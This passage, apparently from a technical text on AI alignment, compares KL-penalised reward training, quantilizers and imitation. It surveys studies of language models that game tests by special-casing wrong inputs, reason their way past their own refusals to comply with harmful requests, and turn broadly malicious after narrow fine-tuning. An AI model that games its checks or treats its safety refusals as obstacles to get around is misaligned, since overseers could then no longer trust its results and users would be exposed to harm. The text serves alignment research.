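The usual compromise is to train the agent on rewards but penalise it for moving away from an imitator. Let π₀ be the imitator, π the agent, R(y) the reward for an action or a whole run y, and β the price of distance (unrelated to the β of the maze experiments). Training then maximises

expected reward under π − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy as follows.

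1. Write the objective as Σ π(y)R(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y)). The probabilities must add up to 1, so add a term λ(Σ π(y) − 1), where λ is a number to be found.
2. At the optimum, a small change in any π(y) makes no difference, so R(y) − β[ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1] + λ = 0.
3. Rearranging gives ln π(y) = ln π₀(y) + R(y)/β + a constant.
4. Taking exponentials gives the answer, where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1:

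π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(R(y)/β) / Z

The best policy therefore multiplies each of the imitator's probabilities by an exponential of the reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this as Bayes' rule, with the imitator as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

Suppose the delivery robot can take the usual corridor, cut through a courtyard, or drop the parcel down the stairwell. The engineer rewards speed but forgets to penalize breakage, so the rewards are 1, 2 and 5, respectively. The imitator gives these actions probabilities of 90%, 9.9% and 0.1%. KL divergence is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms.

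| Price of distance, β | Corridor | Courtyard | Stairwell | KL(agent ‖ imitator) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator alone | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 2 | 84.1% | 15.2% | 0.7% | 0.02 nats |
| 1 | 73.5% | 22.0% | 4.5% | 0.20 nats |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 15.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 nats |

With a penalty weight of 1, the courtyard becomes about twice as likely and the stairwell 45 times as likely. If the imitator had given the stairwell a probability of exactly zero, no finite reward could have raised that probability.

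The size of the reward error matters a great deal. If the stairwell's reward were 20 instead of 5, the robot would use it more than 99.999% of the time even with a penalty weight of 1. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show more generally in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when the reward's errors are light-tailed, meaning very large ones are extremely rare, weakening the penalty can make the agent arbitrarily useful. When the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the imitator. The learned reward models they measured looked light-tailed, but they warn that future sources of reward may not be.

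### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a different way to combine imitation and reward. It ranks the demonstrator's actions by expected reward and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping the demonstrator's relative frequencies. In the stairwell example with q at 10%, the top tenth consists of the stairwell's 0.1% and the courtyard's 9.9%, so the quantilizer chooses the courtyard 99% of the time and the stairwell 1%. Its average reward is 2.03, compared with 1.40 for the policy with a penalty weight of 1, and it drops less than a quarter as many parcels.

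Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, sets out the property behind this. A quantilizer never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution D, the distribution it selects from. For any cost c(a) that is never negative,

expected cost = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ D(a)c(a)/q = (expected cost under D) / q

where Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability for action a. If a broken parcel costs £50, D costs 5p a run on average and the quantilizer at most 50p. The engineer doesn't have to know what the cost is or put a maximum on it. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Taylor also proved that quantilizers are the best strategies among those with this kind of limit on cost.

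Once an action is in the quantilizer's top group, the size of its reward doesn't affect how often the quantilizer chooses it, so raising the stairwell's reward to 20 makes no difference. A KL limit is looser, because a policy with the same KL divergence from D as the 0.1-quantilizer (2.3 nats) could use the stairwell 43% of the time.

Carey worked out when a quantilizer gives the best guarantee, assuming that the demonstrations do reasonably well on whatever the reward leaves out. It does so when the reward can overstate an action's true value by any amount but understate it only by a limited amount. If the reward can understate the value by any amount but overstate it only by a limited amount, the best guarantee comes from either pure imitation or pure optimisation. If both errors are unlimited, only imitation has any guarantee.

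Carey also tested quantilizers on two control tasks and a pinball game, with human demonstrations and deliberately imperfect rewards. The reward-trained agents all exploited the errors in their rewards. For example, a walking robot rewarded for leaning forward fell over, and the pinball agent could trap the ball between two bumpers and collect points indefinitely. Quantilizers did better than these agents in all three tasks, but only the most selective quantilizer in the walking task clearly beat plain imitation. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task in which the guarantee applied.

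Selecting the best runs also leaves less data to learn from. The top tenth of Carey's 380 pinball games is only 38 games. In the elimination argument, cutting 1,000 runs to the best 100 raises the limit on drift from 1.8% to 18%. Copying only the courier's fastest trips could therefore make the robot drift further.

Long runs are also difficult, because a 0.1-quantilizer that makes ten decisions in a row separately can make a sequence up to ten billion times as likely as it is under D. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to repeated decisions and gives an algorithm that finds the policy efficiently, under an assumption about how costs behave. A robot could also avoid the problem by choosing among complete plans. If it drew ten whole routes from the imitator and followed the best, no route would become more than ten times as likely, but it would have to predict how each would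 turn out.

The guarantee also weakens as the engineer demands better trips. If only one trip in 10,000 is good enough, q must be 0.0001 and the cost limit is 10,000 times the base cost. At any q, the agent cannot choose a route that never occurs under D. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, judges that simply optimising less strongly reduces performance too much to be worthwhile, because it restricts all of an agent's planning. It is more favourable to limiting how far ahead an agent plans.

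*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. This works without checking each possible action, but someone has to know that most of the actions in the distribution being sampled are good. For a robot, that distribution is usually an imitation model's estimate of what the demonstrator would do, and the estimate is worst where there are no demonstrations.

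### Room for simple behaviour

*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the penalty measures the agent's distance from an imitator instead of from the demonstrator. Developers of language models, including ChatGPT, have used penalties of this kind. Imitation training should make KL(demonstrator ‖ imitator) small, and the penalty keeps KL(agent ‖ imitator) small. But together they do not limit KL(agent ‖ demonstrator), because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. If the courier never uses the stairwell, while the imitator and the agent both use it 0.1% of the time, KL(demonstrator ‖ imitator) is about 0.001 and KL(agent ‖ imitator) is zero, but KL(agent ‖ demonstrator) is infinite.

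A Bayesian imitator, which averages over all the models that fit its data, should leave such possibilities open. Suppose it gives 99.9% of its weight to a model of the courier's habits, and 0.1% to a model that follows the same habits until the first power cut and then does whatever earns the most reward. The recordings contain no power cut, so both models predict them equally well and the recordings don't change the weights. When the power fails, an agent can switch to the high-reward behaviour while adding at most ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, to its KL divergence from the imitator. This limit holds however long the behaviour lasts, because the imitator soon shifts its weight to the second model and predicts the new behaviour too.

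The theorem generalises this to an ideal imitator that uses the universal prior described earlier, with its weight of 2⁻ⁿ for a model of n bits. Let E be an event that has just happened for the first time, and let v be any value below the best achievable expected reward. Then some policy achieves more than v with

KL(agent ‖ imitator) ≤ K(reward) + K(E) + K(v × h) + d bits

where one bit is 0.69 nats. K is the length of the shortest program that computes something, h is the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far, and d is a constant that covers the code for searching through policies. The proof has these steps.

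1. Take any model in the mixture and write a second program that behaves identically until E happens and then follows the high-reward policy.
2. The second program is longer by at most the number of bits on the right-hand side, here called Δ, so its prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the original.
3. E has never happened before, so the two programs have made the same predictions, and the ratio of their weights is unchanged.
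4. Adding this up over all the models, the imitator gives the high-reward policy at least 2^(−Δ) of its weight. The divergence is therefore at most Δ bits.

If Δ is 50, the agent needs about 35 nats in total for the rest of its existence, which averages 0.000035 nats per action over a million actions. The agent can also imitate faithfully and use none of the 35 nats until a suitable event occurs.

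More demonstrations help very little. They make the simplest unprecedented event more complex to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, every future date is an unprecedented event, and some future dates are very easy to describe.

The theorem shows that a high-reward policy exists that stays close to the imitator, but training may not find it. The theorem does not directly establish harm, so the danger depends on the assumption that near-maximal reward is bad, for instance because the agent gets it by taking control of its own reward. No one can build the ideal imitator, and a neural network may rule out more possibilities than the ideal imitator would. However, the argument does not require the imitator to make any mistake, since even an ideal imitator should be uncertain about what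 the courier would do in a power cut.

### A teacher who says nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in Mixtral, a language model trained to predict text. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. An automatic classifier scored how positive the student's replies were from 0 to 1, and this score was the agent's reward. Mixtral was also the imitator from which they measured the agent's distance. They gave each agent a fixed KL budget for a whole 256-token conversation and built the network so that the agent could control how it used that budget.

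With a budget of 20 nats, the agents learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier scored each empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5. The agents also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. They used most of their nats at the start, and once both sides were silent, staying silent used very few more. With 10 nats, the agents could not make silence certain, but they used almost the whole budget to make it more likely and had moderate success.

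GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of conversations and rated the unmodified Mixtral teacher's above the 20-nat agents' 88.7% of the time and above the 10-nat agents' 84.7% of the time.

With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the imitator would do in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 training conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." The agents were therefore probably further from human teachers than from the imitator.

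They then lengthened the conversations but kept the same total budget, which lowered the average divergence per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats, and more frequent with 20. An agent's behaviour can therefore change completely even when the divergence per token is low, so they advise developers to look at the total divergence.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence is simple, but not because it earns a high reward, so the results don't test whether near-optimal behaviour is simple in general. The results also come from only six trained agents and one flawed reward. The researchers excluded a seventh agent, which had a budget of 10 nats and never learned to earn much reward.

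### Things the demonstrator might not do

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose measuring the agent's distance from the conservative Bayesian imitator, which assigns each action the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns it. They describe this as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

If the true demonstrator is among the plausible models, the lowest probability is never above the demonstrator's own. Each ratio of the agent's probability to the conservative imitator's is then at least as large as its ratio to the demonstrator's, so

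KL(agent ‖ demonstrator) ≤ KL(agent ‖ conservative imitator)

A budget that holds for the conservative imitator therefore also holds for the demonstrator. If the courier would never use the stairwell, the imitator assigns that route zero probability, and any agent with a finite budget must avoid it.

A cautious agent also uses more of its budget on ordinary actions. If one plausible model gives the corridor 90% and another gives it 30%, always taking the corridor uses ln(1/0.3), or 1.2 nats, instead of 0.1. In a power cut, the models' predictions may differ so much that no action fits the budget, and the agent then has to stop and ask for help. This kind of budget would also keep the agent from using many good ideas that no person would have. Cohen and colleagues expect only "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance".

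Where a catastrophe is possible, Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse replacing the conservative imitator with a set of separately trained networks, unless there is a strong argument that the set covers all the relevant possibilities. The five red-door networks described earlier would not cover them all.

### What each measure of closeness bounds

Suppose the imitator has a one-in-a-million chance of doing something harmful during a run, and an engineer limits the agent's distance from the imitator to 0.1. The table shows how likely harm can become under four measures of distance.

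| Measure, with a limit of 0.1 | Event with a one-in-a-million chance under the imitator | Event that is impossible under the imitator |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 10% | 10% |
| KL(imitator ‖ agent) | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| KL(agent ‖ imitator) | 1.2% | 0 |
| Logarithm of the largest probability ratio | 0.00011% | 0 |

Total variation distance is useful for describing how far an agent has drifted by accident, but it is a poor limit on an agent that is seeking reward. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise expected reward, even if the imitation is perfect. In the stairwell example, a limit of 0.02 would let the robot raise the stairwell's probability from 0.1% to 2.1% while leaving the courtyard's unchanged.

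A finite limit on KL(agent ‖ imitator) prevents the agent from doing anything the imitator would never do, but it keeps rare events rare only if the limit is small. With a limit of 10 nats, an event that has a one-in-a-million chance under the imitator can have a 76% chance under the agent. If the same limit applies instead to the logarithm of the largest ratio of agent to imitator probability, the event's chance can rise to at most 2.2%.

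A quantilizer limits the largest ratio between its probabilities and the demonstrator's, so it can't make any event more likely by more than that factor. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) applies the same kind of limit to text, to reduce the risk that a language model reproduces copyrighted material. At each token, the method takes the natural logarithm of the largest ratio between the probabilities it uses and those of a safer model, and subtracts this from a running budget. Whatever is left carries over to later tokens. If the total budget is 2.3, no text up to a set maximum length can be more than ten times as likely as it is under the safer model.

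Limits on the largest probability ratio can also be chained. If the agent is at most ten times as likely as the imitator to take any given action, and the imitator is at most ten times as likely as the courier, then the agent is at most 100 times as likely as the courier. Ordinary imitation doesn't limit the ratio between imitator and courier, because log-probability loss heavily penalises an imitator for failing to expect what the courier does, but hardly penalises it for giving a little probability to things the courier never does. The conservative imitator keeps that ratio at or below 1, as long as the true demonstrator is among its plausible models.

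A tight limit can also preserve a wrong goal. Suppose the imitator has learned to seek red doors and chooses the blue door 1% of the time. If the agent can make each action at most ten times as likely as the imitator does, it can choose the blue door at most 10% of the time, even when the reward is correctly higher for that door.

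## Language models trained on demonstrations and on rewards

Language models are the largest test of the link, because their training starts with large-scale imitation and then adds rewards. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in mostly human text, which amounts to behaviour cloning with millions of demonstrators. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to maths questions. In reward training, the model writes its own answers, and a program or another model scores them.

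"Staying close" can then mean two things. A model is close to its demonstrations if it writes what the demonstrators would have written, and close to its starting model if the latest round of training has changed it little. The two can conflict, since fine-tuning on another model's answers brings a model closer to that demonstrator but may take it far from its starting model. The proposed link is about closeness to demonstrations, but most experiments on language models measure distance from the starting model, if they measure distance at all.

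### How far each kind of training moves a model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning, a form of imitation, moved models further from their starting point than reward training did. They taught a small Qwen 2.5 language model maths, chemistry and the use of software tools, and taught a robot policy to pick up a can. For each skill, they trained dozens of models by supervised fine-tuning and by reward training without a KL penalty. Reward training left older abilities nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning reached the same level on the new skill only by losing much of them. The loss was sharpest when the new skill was maths.

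They looked for the cause in a toy task, where a small network had to name any digit of the same parity as a handwritten one, so "8" was a correct answer for a picture of a 4. They measured how much the network forgot of an earlier task, recognising clothes. When they plotted forgetting against KL(starting model ‖ trained model) on the new task, the results for both methods fell on a single curve. This curve accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 80% for total variation distance and at most 58% for measures of how much the weights had changed. In the language models, the KL curve accounted for 71%.

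An invented example shows why the two methods differ. Suppose the starting network, shown a 4, gives "4" a probability of 50%, each other even digit 2.5%, and the odd digits 40% in total. Let P be the total probability of correct answers, here 0.6. For any new policy q that gives only correct answers,

KL(q ‖ start) = KL(q ‖ start's correct answers, rescaled) + ln(1/P)

The smallest possible KL(trained ‖ start) is therefore ln(1/0.6), or 0.51 nats. The network reaches it by giving odd digits zero probability and keeping the relative probabilities of the even digits unchanged. If the demonstrations always label the picture "8", a network that imitates them perfectly ends up 3.7 nats from the starting network. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the policy nearest the starting one among those that always succeed. Their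 theorem uses KL(trained ‖ start), which predicted forgetting slightly less well than KL(start ‖ trained).

Imitation can limit forgetting as well as reward training does if the demonstrations are chosen well. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose labels for the toy task that kept the network as close as possible to its starting point, supervised fine-tuning forgot even less than reward training. Imitating a reward-trained network's answers gave about the same trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting old ones as reward training. In the chemistry task, the trade-off depended mainly on whether the model learned from its own current answers, and penalising wrong answers made little difference.

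Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. Their checks for forgetting included two safety tests. Removing the KL penalty from reward training usually made little difference, so the penalty was not the main reason reward training caused less forgetting. Fine-tuning on correct answers from the starting model still caused more forgetting than reward training did, which is surprising because those answers are samples from the nearest successful policy in the formula above. One possible reason is that repeated training on a fixed sample pushes a model past the distribution the sample came from. Generating fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced forgetting substantially.

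Engineers can also limit the movement directly. In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) stop training on a token once its probability has risen more than 28% above its value under a recent copy of the model. They fine-tuned two models on long solutions to maths problems and tested them on maths and instruction following.

| Model and test | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Proximal fine-tuning |
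|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, maths | 38.0 | 48.0 | 47.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 73.9 | 54.4 | 73.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 20.1 | 36.8 | 35.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 78.1 | 33.5 | 69.8 |

A short phase of ordinary fine-tuning beforehand improved the maths scores but lost almost all the benefit for instructions.

Staying near the starting model can also preserve a wrong goal, and so can a tight limit on reward training. But these studies mostly measure lost competence, so they provide little evidence about goals.

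### Which method generalises better

An influential 2025 paper by Chu et al. compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) and summed up the difference as "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes". Later work has mostly narrowed that claim.

In *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) used a card game in which a model must combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Llama's success under the new rule peaked at 17.5% early in supervised fine-tuning, then fell to 9.0% while its scores under the old rule kept rising. Reward training brought it back to 15.4%, but could no longer restore the lost performance if supervised fine-tuning had gone on too long. Jin and colleagues conclude that reward training mainly restored an ability the model already had. A face card under the new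 rule is a distinguishing situation for a model that has learned "face cards are worth 10", but with success rates this low, poor arithmetic must explain many of the failures too.

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of supervised fine-tuning's apparent weakness to training with one fixed wording of the instructions. When the training data included varied wordings and written-out reasoning, supervised fine-tuning matched or beat reward training on the paper's benchmarks. This fits the robot results, where breaking a false correlation required varying the right feature.

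Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that stopping training early could also mislead. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 20,000 correct maths solutions with long reasoning. After one pass through the data, the model had gained little outside maths and had become worse at some tasks. After eight passes, its score had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% on a programming test and from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions. A 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or nothing from the same data, and seemed to copy the length of the solutions more than their reasoning.

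The most direct challenge to the slogan is that reward training usually gets more data than supervised fine-tuning. Reward training typically uses eight attempts at each problem, while supervised fine-tuning uses one correct solution. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths and tested it on other kinds of reasoning. Reward training raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised fine-tuning on one solution per problem did worse than reward training. With about 39,000 correct solutions, the same number as in reward training, it came close. It caught up with the addition of about 98,000 attempts that had wrong answers, perhaps because many of them contained sound intermediate steps.

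Supervised fine-tuning outperformed reward training when 90% of the demonstrations came from the reward-trained model and 10% from a larger one. The best imitation-trained model therefore depended on earlier reward training, but the result suggests that much of the advantage comes from the data that reward training produces, as Shenfeld and colleagues also found. Hou and colleagues report that larger data sets covered more of the rarely used solution methods, and that these methods helped on new tasks.

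None of these comparisons directly tests for unintended goals, but Ren and colleagues found that their models complied with many more harmful requests after training on correct maths solutions. The models often justified complying, for instance by reasoning that the answer was "for educational purposes". Such justifications appeared in 6.3% of responses before training and 67.3% after it. After training on the same solutions with the long reasoning removed, the figure was 31.0%.

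The demonstrations contained no harmful requests, so measuring how far they were from the model's output on maths would not have predicted this. Ren and colleagues suggest that the models learned to keep looking for a way past obstacles, and treated their own refusals as obstacles. Throughout the training data, that habit leads to the same actions as the goal of solving the maths problem.

### Broad misalignment from narrow demonstrations

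Betley et al. (2025) fine-tuned language models to write code with security flaws and found that the models also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) explains that it differs from an ordinary jailbreak because the model can still refuse a direct request for harmful help while giving misaligned answers to open-ended questions about power or society. Other researchers have since produced emergent misalignment in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports.

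Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, reproduced the result with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, using insecure code and a second data set of answers that cheat the grader. In both cases, fine-tuning on closely matched examples without the bad behaviour produced no broad misalignment, so fine-tuning alone was not the cause. They also created a milder version in which the assistant expressed odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on these answers also made the model somewhat misaligned, but training on popular tastes did not. They propose that the model treats the odd answers as signs of ill intent and shifts towards a generally malicious character.

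A character who writes insecure code out of malice produces the same demonstrations as one who writes it without malice. Questions about politics can distinguish the two, but the training data contain none. This is an odd example of inner misalignment because the goal the designers meant to instil was itself undesirable, but they did not intend the bad behaviour to extend beyond code.

The misalignment appears as fine-tuning brings the model closer to its demonstrations of insecure code, so closeness to the demonstrations does not predict the harm. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several learning schedules to find a model that fitted the narrow data equally well and stayed better aligned, but they found no strong example. They found some signs that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning could predict how misaligned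 its answer would be afterwards.

Distance from the starting model may be more useful. Soligo et al. (2026) used a KL loss to find ways to fine-tune that avoid the broad misalignment. This makes sense because the starting model answers questions about politics acceptably, and a model held close to it on those questions has to do the same. This approach works only because engineers already trust the starting model's answers to those questions.

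### A reward hacker from clean examples

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) made a model cheat more often by training it only on honest solutions. The model had to write a short program and was given some tests, one of which was wrong. An honest program fails the wrong test, but a program can pass it by recognising its input and returning the incorrect answer the test expects. This is a form of reward hacking, or gaming the score instead of doing the task.

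The experiment had four steps.

1. Ask GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for solutions, with an instruction to pass the tests even by special-casing. It cheated 28% of the time.
2. Keep only honest solutions, along with the reasoning that led to them.
3. Remove the instruction to cheat and fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on what remains.
4. Test it on new problems of the same kind.

After training on data with the instruction removed, the model cheated significantly more often than before. When Azarbal and colleagues left the instruction in the training data, cheating fell. The increase likely came from the reasoning in the honest solutions, which taught the model to think about cheating unprompted and sometimes to do it. Half of these solutions included reasoning about the tests, 32% included a stated intention to pass them, and 20% included a remark that one was wrong. In one solution, the reasoning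 included the option of working around the wrong test before the decision to implement the correct logic.

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* used only 146 training examples. In the discussion of the paper, one reader suspected that the automatic judge had missed some cheating. Azarbal replied that a manual check had found two or three such solutions, which the researchers removed, and that the effect had first appeared in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge. Another reader suggested training on the answers without the reasoning to test more directly whether the reasoning caused the effect, and Azarbal agreed that this would be valuable.

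The same data increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a lot to begin with. But in every model, removing the instruction led to more cheating than leaving it in. Azarbal and colleagues say this effect is almost certainly not why leading models cheat.

The total variation distance between the model's solutions and the demonstrations is at least the rate at which the model cheats, because the filtered examples contain no cheating and the test problems are of the same kind. The harm therefore required a departure from the demonstrations, as the link predicts, but an engineer who trusted the clean labels would not have expected one. The demonstrator had also acted on an instruction that the imitator could not see, just as the courier read labels outside the camera's view.

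Reward training can also produce such traits, so avoiding imitation would not prevent the problem. In MacDiarmid et al. (2025), models learned to cheat on coding tasks through reward training and became misaligned more broadly.

### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

If a model can learn a trait because an instruction was left out of its training examples, adding an instruction might prevent this. Two groups independently developed this idea in 2025 and called it inoculation prompting. Engineers edit the training examples to include an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, fine-tune as usual, and remove the instruction before the model is used.

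Tan and colleagues demonstrated inoculation prompting on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught GPT-4.1 to write in both Spanish and capitals. When every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often in capitals. In all three of their emergent misalignment data sets, training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced misaligned answers, although the models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

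Tan and colleagues think the instruction works by making the trait less surprising. Suppose a model would answer in Spanish with a probability of 0.001 without the instruction and 0.99 with it. The log-probability loss on that choice is 6.9 without the instruction and 0.01 with it, so training has little left to correct. The same reasoning could explain an earlier result from Betley et al., in which insecure code caused less broad misalignment when the user had requested it for teaching purposes.

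In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on four kinds of flawed demonstrations. For the one that closely resembles the red-door problem, they trained a Llama model to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which reviews that mentioned ambience always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 0 to 2. The test data reversed this pattern. The best instruction told the model during training to give higher scores to reviews that mentioned ambience, and it recovered most of the accuracy lost to the false cue. Instructions about an irrelevant feature, such as shoe size, were much less effective.

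In another of their tests, every demonstration came from a program that cheated, yet two of the four inoculation instructions each produced a model that solved more problems correctly than the starting model. Presumably these models still learned to write code in the right format.

The wording of an inoculation prompt can matter a great deal. For a model that learned to agree with users, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing the instruction that best elicits the unwanted behaviour before training. In four cases, the correlation between how strongly an instruction elicited the behaviour and how well it prevented it ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. In a fifth, none of the instructions elicited any cheating, so the method could not rank them. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) also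 describes inoculation prompts that often failed to elicit the trait, perhaps because the models refused harmful requests.

The protection is also incomplete. Tan and colleagues found that telling an inoculated model "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misalignment, although its training had not included those words. As with most remedies for false cues, engineers also need some idea of what the unwanted trait is.

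Inoculation is hard to reconcile with the claim that staying close to the demonstrations makes a model safe. Every maths demonstration was in Spanish, but the inoculated model answers in English in ordinary use. It is therefore further from its demonstrations than the model without inoculation, and closer to how it behaved before training. This is an improvement when the demonstrations contain something unwanted.

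### Choosing among imitated policies

Reward training after imitation can cause failures that neither stage would cause alone. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a deliberately simple example. They put either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" before each of a set of multiple-choice science questions, then wrote demonstrations for two characters. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while Bob does the reverse. Both characters begin their responses by giving their name.

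They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on equal numbers of demonstrations from both. The model learned to pick each name about half the time and then act accordingly, with an accuracy of 0.40 under either label. Next, they rewarded correct answers only on questions with label A. Accuracy on those questions rose to 0.63, but it fell to zero on the same questions with label B.

The model refused under label B because it had learned to act as Alice, who refuses under that label, not because it had lost the ability to answer. Rewarding label B instead taught the model to act as Bob, with the opposite result.

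The proposition behind the experiment treats the model as a fixed set of policies with adjustable weights. Let policy i have weight wᵢ and average reward rᵢ on the training tasks, and let R be the average reward of the whole mixture. Each weight comes from a score ηᵢ through the usual formula

wᵢ = e^(ηᵢ) / Σ e^(ηⱼ)

Continuous reward training then changes the scores at the rate

dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ × (rᵢ − R)

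If Alice earns 0.6 and Bob earns nothing, and each has a weight of one half, then R is 0.3. Alice's score rises at a rate of 0.15 and Bob's falls at the same rate. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the weight of every policy that earns less than the best reward shrinks to zero. If several policies tie for the best reward, the weight of any that starts with a larger weight keeps growing relative to the weights of those that start with smaller ones. The equation has no term for what a policy does outside the training tasks.

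A KL penalty gives little protection here unless it is strict. In the ideal mixture, switching from a half-and-half choice to Alice every time produces a KL divergence of only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, per answer. The switch also keeps the model entirely within its demonstrations, since they included Alice's refusals under label B, and only raises the share of refusals from half the answers to all of them.

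Two larger versions work the same way. In one, each of 20 policies answered questions under three of six labels, and rewards for three labels cut accuracy on the other three to zero. In the other, the labels were years, and the model at first mostly followed a policy that stopped answering after 2024. Rewards for 2025 questions made it switch to a policy that stopped after 2025, and rewards for 2026 questions then made it switch to one that stopped after 2026. Accuracy on questions labelled 2027 stayed at zero throughout. Developers who kept retraining such a model on recent tasks would fix its failures on those tasks, but it would still fail on the next year's.

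The set-up is very artificial. Barzdukas and colleagues wrote the refusals into the demonstrations, gave each policy a name, and labelled every question. The effect also occurred in other models with up to 27 billion parameters, and when two different kinds of question replaced the labels. It was weaker when the policies differed in their reasoning language instead of announcing a name. But they found it hard to remove all the artificial features at once. They present the experiment as proof that such failures are possible. It does not estimate how often ordinary pretraining leaves a model with policies that differ in this way.

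The accuracy figures also need a small correction because the researchers always took the model's most probable answer, which exaggerates slight imbalances between Alice and Bob. When they instead sampled answers in proportion to the model's probabilities in a preliminary test, accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.60, as the simple theory predicts.

### Could curated data replace rewards?

If reward training can select a bad policy from a mixture, developers might do without it. Some alignment writers go further and argue that imitation of carefully chosen data largely solves inner alignment. They reason that reward training favours any behaviour that scores well, so a reward learner will find and exploit errors in the scoring, while imitation training gives no reward for doing so. On this view, if 99% of the training data show good behaviour and 1% bad, a capable imitator should behave well about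 99% of the time, at least in situations like those in the data.

They propose including many examples of both good and bad AI behaviour in pretraining, labelling which is which, and then having the model generate only the kind labelled good. Korbak et al. (2023) and Maini et al. (2025) tested versions of this and found that it worked better than adding the same lessons in fine-tuning. Under this proposal, each model could be imperfectly reliable because several models could check one another. If three models are each right 90% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right 97.2% of the time.

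Critics reply, among other things, that the system might not be capable enough. Nobody can collect demonstrations of a business plan that no one has thought of, and people learn such things partly through something like reward. If reinforcement learning is necessary for the most capable systems, a plan that forbids it would prevent developers from building them. Defenders answer that developers could label a large set of attempts as good enough or not and train on those by imitation. But developers would still need a source of good attempts at a new task. In Hou and colleagues' experiments, most of the best demonstrations came from a model that had already had reward training.

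Another reply is that imitation can create the same wrong goals as training on rewards. A model could learn flattery from a data set of answers that people like, just as it could from a reward for pleasing them. An agent that keeps learning after training may also reinterpret its goals in ways its designers did not foresee.

In fine-tuning experiments, models don't always reproduce the distribution of behaviour in their training data, as Azarbal and colleagues' reward hacker shows. Emergent misalignment shows that a model can go badly wrong on questions unlike its training data. A vote won't help if all the voters have learned the same proxy. The labels are the more promising part of the proposal. Like inoculation, which has worked in several experiments, they give the model a reason for the bad examples other than "this is how I behave". But someone still has to recognise the bad behaviour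 to label it.

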